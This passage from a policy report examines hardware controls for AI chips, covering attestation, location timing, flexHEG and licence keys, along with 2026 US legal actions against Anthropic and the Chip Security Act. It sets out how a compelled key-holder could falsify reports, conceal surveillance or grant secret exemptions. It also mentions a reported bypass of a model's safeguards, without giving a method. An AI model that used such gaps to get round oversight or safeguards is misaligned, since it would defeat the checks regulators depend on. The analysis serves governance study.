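| Device identity keys and certificates | Chip maker | In use |
| Firmware signing | Chip maker | In use |
| Attestation services | Chip maker, or an outside verifier that needs the chip maker's data | In commercial use; a version that could resist a hostile state needs research |
| Trusted execution environments | Makers of the AI chip and of the server's main processor | In commercial use; proving facts about a whole training run needs research |
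| Usage reports from cloud records | Cloud operator | Deployable now |
| Usage reports from a meter in the chip | Whoever signs the meter's firmware | Needs research |
| Location verification | Chip maker and whoever runs the timing servers | Near-term, with a first commercial tool |
| Periodic licences to operate | Regulator, treaty partners or chip maker | Needs research |
| Custody of model weights | Developer | Encryption in use; chips that enforce where a model may run are only a proposal |

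Cloud operators could report customers' computing use today, since they already record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing and other business purposes. Programs trained on such data have distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their workloads. Chips do not sign these records, so an operator under a government order could change them without anyone else's key.

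A meter inside the chip would be harder for the operator to alter. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and firmware can access them. The survey cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Tally's product is still a research project.

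One proposal for operating licences would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Another would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which would disable part of the chip without a licence. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. This design stores the licensor's public key permanently in the chip so that a smuggler cannot replace it, but this also means that nobody can replace it if the private key is stolen or seized.

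Chip makers may want such controls for their own reasons. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who have connected large numbers of NVIDIA's gaming chips to train AI, in breach of the company's terms. If a chip maker built a licensing system to stop this, the keys would exist before any government asked for them.

The first trusted execution environments on NVIDIA's AI chips protected only a single chip, which made them of little use for large training runs. On the newer Blackwell chips, they also encrypt the links between chips in a system and protect a model's weights throughout use, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). But a large training run can occupy thousands of chips in many machines, and a regulator would need proof about all of them.

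The developer normally holds the keys to its model's weights. To run the model in another company's data centre, it can send the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only after the chips there pass attestation, which NVIDIA describes as a "gatekeeper". A false attestation could therefore expose the weights.

### One attestation from start to finish

NVIDIA publishes few details of how its chips carry out attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process from intercepted messages between the company's software and an H100. A regulator that wanted to know what an H100 in a distant data centre was running would rely on a checking program, the verifier, which runs on the same server inside a trusted execution environment that Intel or AMD provides.

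1. During manufacture, the factory burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into the chip. NVIDIA signs a certificate, which is a statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA chip. The regulator has to trust that nobody kept a copy of the secret and that NVIDIA signs certificates only for real chips.
2. When the chip starts, code that nobody can change begins a series of checks, and the chip loads only firmware with a valid signature from NVIDIA. The chip combines its secret with fingerprints of the firmware to make a second key pair, the attestation key, and uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for it. At this step the regulator depends on whoever controls NVIDIA's firmware-signing key.
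3. The verifier collects five certificates. They lead from the attestation key to the device identity key, then through two intermediate NVIDIA keys to NVIDIA's root key, which signs its own certificate. The verifier uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the server's copy. Anyone who controlled the root key could create a false chain that passed this check.
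4. The verifier asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has cancelled any of the certificates. The possible answers are "good", "revoked" and "unknown", according to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*. The regulator relies on NVIDIA to report a compromised key and not to reject a sound one.
5. The chip sends a report with 64 records, each containing the fingerprint of something it has measured, such as a piece of firmware or a setting. It signs the report with the attestation key. The regulator has to trust the parts of the chip that take the measurements.
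6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed list of approved fingerprints and compares it with the report. If they match, the chip passes. As in Tally's case, the verifier accepts whatever the company has put on the list.

The regulator also needs proof that nobody has altered the verifier. That comes from a separate attestation by the server's main processor, whose certificates lead to Intel or AMD.

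*C8s* (2026), a design for confidential cloud computing, calls the chip maker the "endorser", the party that vouches for the device. NVIDIA also supplies the list of approved fingerprints and offers a cloud service that verifies devices and returns a signed result, according to its *Architecture Overview*. A regulator can avoid the cloud service by running its own verifier. But Intel, which offers customers a local verifier for NVIDIA chips, says this verifier still depends on NVIDIA for the approved fingerprints and the status of certificates. Replacing the certificates is also difficult, because NVIDIA does not support attestation certificates from anyone else for the separate security chips that protect some of its products.

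A regulator that wanted to keep its own approved list would need NVIDIA to show it the source code. Gu and colleagues found that most of the relevant code is either locked inside the chip or available only as compiled programs, which are hard to inspect.

This arrangement suits a bank that rents chips and wants protection from the cloud operator, because NVIDIA has no obvious reason to help the operator cheat unless a government orders it to.

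### Checking where a chip is

The device's keys can also help to show roughly where it is. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Another computer closer to the landmark cannot answer for the chip, because it lacks the chip's private key. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

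The division by two accounts for the signal going out and coming back. Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, or 3,000 km in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. In glass fibre, light covers only about 200 km per millisecond, so the limit falls to about 1,000 km. This tighter limit assumes that the signal went through fibre all the way, while the vacuum limit holds for any connection.

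Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the landmark were in Singapore, a reply from the chip in 10 milliseconds would rule out mainland China, all of which is more than 1,500 km away, but not Thailand or Vietnam. Several landmarks in different places would narrow the area.

Time spent in routers and in the chip itself loosens the limit. If equipment used up 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip could be no more than 600 km away by fibre, but the landmark measures only the total time, so the limit has to stay at the longer distance. A data centre could also delay a reply on purpose, but it could not make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is near, while a slow one gives little information about its location. *Unprivileged Topology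 Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls this "one-sided evidence". Its tests located one chip to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, and another only to within 298 km where they were sparse.

That paper also proposes identifying a chip by small timing differences between its processing units, so the identity check would not need the chip maker's keys. The method is designed for data centres that cooperate, and it does not show whether the chip's firmware can be trusted.

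Estimates of how soon location checks could work have shortened. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimated about one year and noted that a rudimentary version already worked on H100 chips. They put the cost at less than $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The checks cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip must be switched on and connected to reply.

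*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was more guarded. It found that timing checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a feasible but "non-trivial" price. CSET also warned that the checks' serious shortcomings had received too little attention. Only timing checks and physical inspections met its criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, as Tavenner reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up the leads, which is sensible because the checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

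NVIDIA has already built a tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, and a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location verification on exported chips. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip makers run the landmarks used for this verification. CSET prefers a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET's plan offers more protection against orders to a chip maker, because NVIDIA would no longer control both the chips' certificates and the timing records. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that anyone who controls a landmark can falsify its measurements. The third party would need the American agency's approval, so the same government could put pressure on both it and NVIDIA.

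Timing checks alone only report a chip's location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, suggested that regulators might later lock or slow down chips in forbidden places. That would add a way to stop chips remotely, and another key to protect.

### FlexHEG: a guard around the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a more ambitious design called flexHEG. It would seal an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could check it, encrypt it and sign statements about it.

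Suppose 1,000 of these chips train a model together. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations. The processors then combine their counts and sign a statement that the total was below 10^26. A regulator learns that the run stayed under the threshold but does not see the exact total, the data or the model. The guarantee processors could also encrypt the finished weights so that only chosen flexHEG devices could decrypt them. A laboratory could then let customers abroad run the model without letting them copy it.

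If someone tries to break into the enclosure, a circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the private key, so the device can no longer sign statements that others will accept. The circuit could also ruin the AI chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. The designers keep the circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which rules out one way for a compelled manufacturer to destroy its customers' chips.

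The design may still contain a remote stop. To keep devices up to date, the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless it installed a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. Whoever signs the updates could then halt every chip within three months by refusing to sign any. The designers say that flexHEGs that verify claims but enforce no rules would give states no coercive power they did not already have. That is true only if the chips keep working without updates. The designers accept that such a worldwide system could invite serious abuse, and their main safeguard is to require several states to approve every rule.

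FlexHEG would be more open than NVIDIA's present system, because its designers want to publish the design and code for anyone to check. Nobody has yet built one or tested it against physical attack. The designers expect that strong physical security could take several years and that early versions may have to compromise on it. Even a perfect device would have limits, such as being unable to detect whether someone using it to search software for flaws means to repair them or exploit them.

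### Four ways to misuse the keys

The table sets out what these keys and services would let a compelled holder do. Some of the mechanisms do not exist yet.

| Abuse | Key or control involved | Could outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|
| False reports about computation, location or firmware | Keys for firmware, certificates or the approved list; control of landmarks or cloud records | Only by comparing the reports with independent evidence, such as inspections or electricity use |
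| Hidden surveillance of data or model weights | Keys for firmware, certificates or the approved list | Unlikely, unless independent experts examine the firmware or staff spot unexpected network traffic |
| Refusal of service | Licence key, update key or certificate-status service | Yes, almost at once, though the reason may stay secret |
| Changed rules, such as a new limit or a secret exemption | Key that signs the rules or the firmware enforcing them | A new limit shows when it blocks someone's work; an exemption may not show at all |

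Refusing service would do less harm today than under some of the proposals. If NVIDIA marked a chip's certificate as revoked, the chip could keep computing, but customers who insist on attestation would no longer trust it with their data. They would probably find out quickly, since the sample certificate-status response in NVIDIA's documentation is valid for only 24 hours. If chips needed a licence to run, refusing to issue one would slow or stop the chip. The feasibility survey rates remote disablement as technically possible after more research but politically speculative, because it would give the few states that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, power over everyone who buys them.

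A secret exemption may be the hardest abuse to detect. Even if every count the chips reported were true, a laboratory working for the government could train a model that the rules forbid others to train.

### Would evidence of tampering help?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that oversight does not need tamper-proof chips. A company trying to avoid reporting or licence fees will mostly look for software flaws, many of which existing protections such as signed firmware can deal with. A well-funded criminal group might attack selected chips with laboratory equipment. A state could open and rewire a chip, but even a state could hardly do this to thousands of chips one by one. The survey concludes that cheating should cost companies and criminals more than compliance, and that an attack by a state should leave traces for inspectors to find. It compares this approach to that of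 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tries to detect cheating but cannot physically prevent it.

This is a reasonable standard against a state that attacks chips in its own data centres, but it helps much less when the manufacturer acts under orders. An official update leaves the enclosure intact, has a valid signature and matches the approved list, so an inspector looking for damage would find none.

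The survey does describe a related danger, a compromised supply chain, as the more serious threat from states, because a weakness added during design or manufacture would spread through a whole production run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of checks inside the chip, and adds that owners may have to replace insecure chips.

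Inspectors can look for weaknesses in hardware by taking sample components apart and comparing them with the published design, as the flexHEG designers suggest. If every chip has the weakness, examining one may be enough, provided the inspectors recognise it. If only 1 chip in 100 has it, inspectors who dismantle 100 chips at random from a large batch will miss it about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Sampling would do little to detect an altered update sent to one data centre, unless the inspectors examined the firmware there.

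Independent measurements are more promising in Tally's case. On the same chips at the same efficiency, the real training run would have used more than three times the electricity implied by the false count. Power meters could reveal the gap, and the survey rates rough monitoring of this kind as deployable now. But nobody has published its error rate for detecting AI training, and the data centre could claim that it used the extra power for weather simulations. The electricity company may also be in Tally's home country and subject to orders from the same government that gave Tally its orders.

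## How have governments compelled AI developers?

In 2026 the US government twice used legal powers against an AI developer, Anthropic. In March the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic's Claude models from its supply chain because the company would not drop two limits on their military use. In June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two newer models. Both actions restricted who could use Anthropic's models, but neither shows a state ordering a hidden access mechanism in a model. No published order has made a chip maker misuse its keys.

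Most of the measures were procurement sanctions, in which the government stopped buying from Anthropic and restricted its contractors' dealings with the company. The loss of business can push a company or its competitors to accept terms they would otherwise refuse, even though a procurement sanction does not order them to do anything.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
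| 24 February | Warning that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without limits | Threat | The Pentagon chose sanctions instead |
| 27 February | President's instruction to federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Procurement sanction | A California court ruled it unlawful |
| 27 February | Ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Procurement sanction | The same court ruled it unlawful |
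| 3 March | Supply-chain-risk designation under section 3252 | Procurement sanction | The same court set it aside on 27 August |
| 3 March | Supply-chain-risk designation under section 4713 | Procurement sanction | An appeal court upheld it on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| 12 June | Licence requirement for foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Service order | The Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June |

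### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon used special versions called Claude Gov from March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail what happened next.

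Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for purposes including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and fire without a human decision. Both limits were only contractual, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means.

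In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated, and that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said it supported every other lawful use for national security.

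The Pentagon objected to giving a supplier a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told the court that in December the company's leaders had proposed that the military call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander would have good reason to distrust a tool whose use might depend on a phone call in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic had offered the exception to relax its limits, and it also said that operational decisions were "the role of the military".

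On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

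The Pentagon mainly threatened a service order, since removing a contractual limit requires no engineering. But Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some tasks. If the Pentagon had used the Act to demand a version that would not refuse them, Anthropic would have had to train one, which would have made the demand a capability order. The government did not invoke the Act, so no court has decided whether the Act could authorize either demand.

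Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government was demanding up to six more months of service from a company it called a security risk. Amodei had already offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

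### The two designations

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a sensitive military information system, such as one used for intelligence or command. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information-technology product to "deny" or disrupt its use, among other harms. Under both laws, the official must find that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lawfare found only one earlier public use of either power.

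Michael made the security case in a four-page memorandum, writing that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The Pentagon, he argued, would then be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. As evidence of hostility, he cited Anthropic's statements to the press and an executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the contractor as the software company Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

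Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the executive's questions. Before the designations, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use of Claude, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it. The government also pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

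### The California ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts, because only the federal appeal court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) can review action under section 4713. The California court temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March, as Anthropic (2026) said in its appeal court brief. On 27 August, the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing before imposing the penalties, and had gone beyond what section 3252 allows.

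The judge found that once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot open, alter or shut it down, or see military users' requests. Anthropic can change how Claude behaves only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. By the end of the case, the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, leaving only its argument that it could not trust Anthropic.

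The judge also doubted that officials believed their own warnings. A few days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had considered declaring it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model.

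These facts are good evidence that officials did not expect sabotage. They are weaker evidence against the simpler concern that Anthropic might decline to supply something the military needed. The judge accepted that the Pentagon could address that concern by choosing another supplier, but ruled that it could not impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic for its views.

The designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the court that the designation would not stop military contractors from using Claude for other customers, or from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. Even so, Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the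 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Why the appeal court treated influence as a risk

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war in order to spare one company a "relatively contained" financial loss. On 25 September the judges upheld the designation by two votes to one.

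Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) started from Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude that prevent the model from doing certain things. These restrictions had stopped government users more than once. A dispute over a military operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

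Under section 4713, a supply-chain risk includes the risk that any person will "manipulate" a product's design so as to "deny" its function. The majority held that this does not require a bad motive. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

Anthropic objected that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using models "trapped in amber". A developer can therefore count as a risk even if it cannot reach the copy its customer is running. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might use its control of the design to block work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US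 government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The majority also rejected the argument that the Pentagon should have tried a milder measure, holding that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

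Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had openly told its customer which uses it would not permit. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

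The difference in wording between the two laws gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" in section 4713, where section 3252 has "an adversary" and "subvert". The D.C. Circuit therefore had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the older, narrower definition. But it is odd to describe an open refusal as manipulation. The argument about future versions is also weaker than it looks, because the Pentagon can test each one and decline to install it. Tests may miss a rare fault, but the California judge found no explanation in the government's record of why they would not be enough.

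On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary and argues that Congress's words point to different threats. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

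### What the ruling means for others with control over a model

The words "any person" cover more than developers, so the majority's reasoning could apply to anyone who can change or stop an AI system after the government starts using it. Suppose the Pentagon bought chips whose operating licences expire unless a group of foreign regulators renews them. Even if the regulators had never refused a renewal and wanted the power only to enforce a treaty, they could "deny" the chips' function, and under the majority's reading their motives would not matter. The same argument would apply to Tally if its next update could slow a chip that exceeded a limit.

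The ruling may not go quite that far. If the ability to issue an update were enough, almost every software supplier would be a supply-chain risk. The majority also relied on an actual dispute over contract terms and on occasions when Claude had refused government requests, and the Pentagon must still show that an exclusion is necessary. A company that only counts operations and has never refused the government anything would have a better case than Anthropic. CCIA, an American technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

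Section 4713 also applies only to government procurement. The Pentagon could use it to keep Tally's counter out of military systems, but not to make a private laboratory remove the counter from its own chips. Excluding the counter from military systems would still leave a large gap in any count meant to include military AI. Foreign governments might learn of the gap if the exclusion were public, as Anthropic's was, but a secret order to report a false total might leave no sign.

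A developer can also respond to the ruling by giving up control, accepting every lawful use in its contracts and training fewer refusals into the models it sells to the military. The Pentagon would then have obtained a change in the models' behaviour without issuing a capability order.

### The letter of 12 June

American export law normally restricts what companies send abroad. The Commerce Department uses an "is-informed" letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may otherwise allow. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and it does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

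Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic on 12 June. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company needed a licence to export or transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5, or to give any foreign person access to them. The letter could apply to Anthropic's staff in the United States because American export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person as an export, even if both people are in the same office.

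Anthropic turned the models off for Americans too, saying it could not block only foreigners at short notice. A company with 500 employees may use a single business account, and Anthropic cannot tell from a request whether the person who typed it is a citizen. Blocking foreign internet addresses would miss foreigners in the United States and cut off Americans travelling abroad.

The government was concerned about cyberattacks. According to press reports, an American company had told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. A user who bypassed them could ask a model to find flaws unknown to a software maker and write working code to exploit them. A foreign intelligence service would value that ability, and Mayer Brown considers that the public record gives the government's fear a factual basis. If the danger was real, the models would have remained available while the government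 waited for a new law or a public consultation.

Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. The public cannot easily judge between these accounts, because the government has not published its evidence and Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the risk.

Just Security noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic and that some people suspected a connection with the Pentagon dispute. A later announcement by another developer somewhat weakens that suspicion. On 26 June, the developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. So officials were worried about more than one company, although they sent Anthropic a binding letter and, as far as the public knows, only made a request to its competitor.

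The Commerce Department relaxed its own letter the same day to let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after tests of a safeguard. If the safeguard was a condition for restoring access, the government used a service order to obtain a technical change. This change would have made misuse harder, but a government could also withhold access until a company weakened a protection.

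The letter was less secret than a British technical capability notice. The government did not publish the letter, but Anthropic announced it the day it arrived, so customers and lawyers could question the order within days. By contrast, the British courts took almost two years to confirm that Apple had received a notice.

### Can export law control access to a model?

The letter relied on two legal powers. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

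The first difficulty is whether a model is "technology" under these rules. The Act defines technology as information that is necessary to develop, produce or use some other product, and the letter did not identify such a product. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule did cover weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

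It is also disputed whether using a model over the internet is an export. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

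Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the power did not yet exist. The advisory opinions are better evidence for that view than the bill, since members of Congress sometimes propose a law only to remove doubt. But the government could argue that a model able to write a cyberattack on request delivers something much closer to controlled technology than ordinary cloud software does.

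The letter's scope is harder to defend. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, yet the letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. The power over emerging technologies may be a better basis for a worldwide restriction, but Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using either basis this way. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. The department lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, which left little time for a court to rule.

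If the department applied the same reasoning elsewhere, many companies that let foreigners use AI systems remotely might need licences. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which the department was concerned only with what these models could do in a cyberattack. On the broad reading, an American Tally might need a licence to send a foreign regulator a signed count, however accurate the count was.

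## Has state pressure reached the tracking of AI chips?

Two governments have pressed NVIDIA over tracking exported AI chips. Since 2025, members of the US Congress have tried to make chip designers prove that their exports have not reached China illegally, while China's internet regulator has demanded proof that NVIDIA cannot track its chips or shut them down from abroad. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain hidden controls, and later released its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it said that some foreign cloud companies would have to use the software, though no published order required this.

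### How the Chip Security Act began

In March 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, had no plans to require tracking of AI chips. Its head, Alan Estevez, said somebody would first have to show that tracking was workable, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports* (2024). CNAS (2024), an American think tank, noted that neither exporters nor officials could reliably tell who held a chip after it left the country, so the controls treated honest and dishonest buyers alike. Smuggled chips can pass through many companies and countries, and Transformer describes the agency's resources for following them as extremely constrained.

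In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who had once designed chips as a physicist, told Reuters he was planning a bill to check that exported chips stayed where their licences allowed and to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Foster said much of the necessary technology was already in NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

The *Chip Security Act* (2025), which he and others introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives that May, required only the first of these. Within 180 days of enactment, every advanced AI chip would need location verification before export. But the commerce secretary would also have to study further mechanisms, including ways to check what work a chip was doing and to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips, and then require any that seemed appropriate. These mechanisms could serve "any national security or foreign policy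 objective" the secretary chose, so a tool for catching smugglers could have given Washington much wider control over foreign data centres.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that month that there was "no evidence" of its AI chips being smuggled to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

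### What the 2026 text would require

The revised bill no longer insists on location signals. It asks for a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", such as a country under an American arms embargo. The sponsors offered a similar text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), lists four kinds of mechanism:

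- periodic inspections or stocktakes at the approved site
- periodic assurances from a company that it can account for all the chips
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server
- anything else that the commerce secretary finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The bill calls the second option "attestations". These are statements by a company, unlike the attestation described earlier, in which a chip signs a statement about itself.

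The secretary could require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. An American cloud operator could give assurances about its data centres abroad if it kept continuous and secure control of the chips. A foreign operator could do so only if the secretary judged it reliable. The secretary might therefore accept assurances from an American company but require a location signal from its Malaysian competitor. The bill does not direct the secretary to apply any of these requirements to chips inside the United States.

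| Provision | May 2025 | 2026 versions |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification | Any approved mechanism that can detect diversion |
| Deadline after the bill becomes law | 180 days | One year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| If the study finds suitable ones | Commerce must require them within two more years | Commerce may require them within two more years |
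| Disabling smuggled chips | Commerce must study methods | June text does not direct Commerce to require a "kill switch" |

In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects to the longer deadlines and to the word "periodic". Rehman argues that at least some visits should be unannounced, because an operator that knows when inspectors are coming can bring chips back for the day or hide records. The criticism is sound, though the secretary could still order surprise visits.

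The June provision on kill switches states only that nothing in the bill directs the secretary to require them or geofencing, which restricts what a chip does outside an approved area. This leaves both possible under another law, and the bill expressly preserves the secretary's other export-control powers.

The bill would also let the secretary keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip it covers and require designers, sellers and others in the supply chain to provide that information. If the secretary chose location signals, the government would have a capability order requiring the signals and the power to issue data orders for the results.

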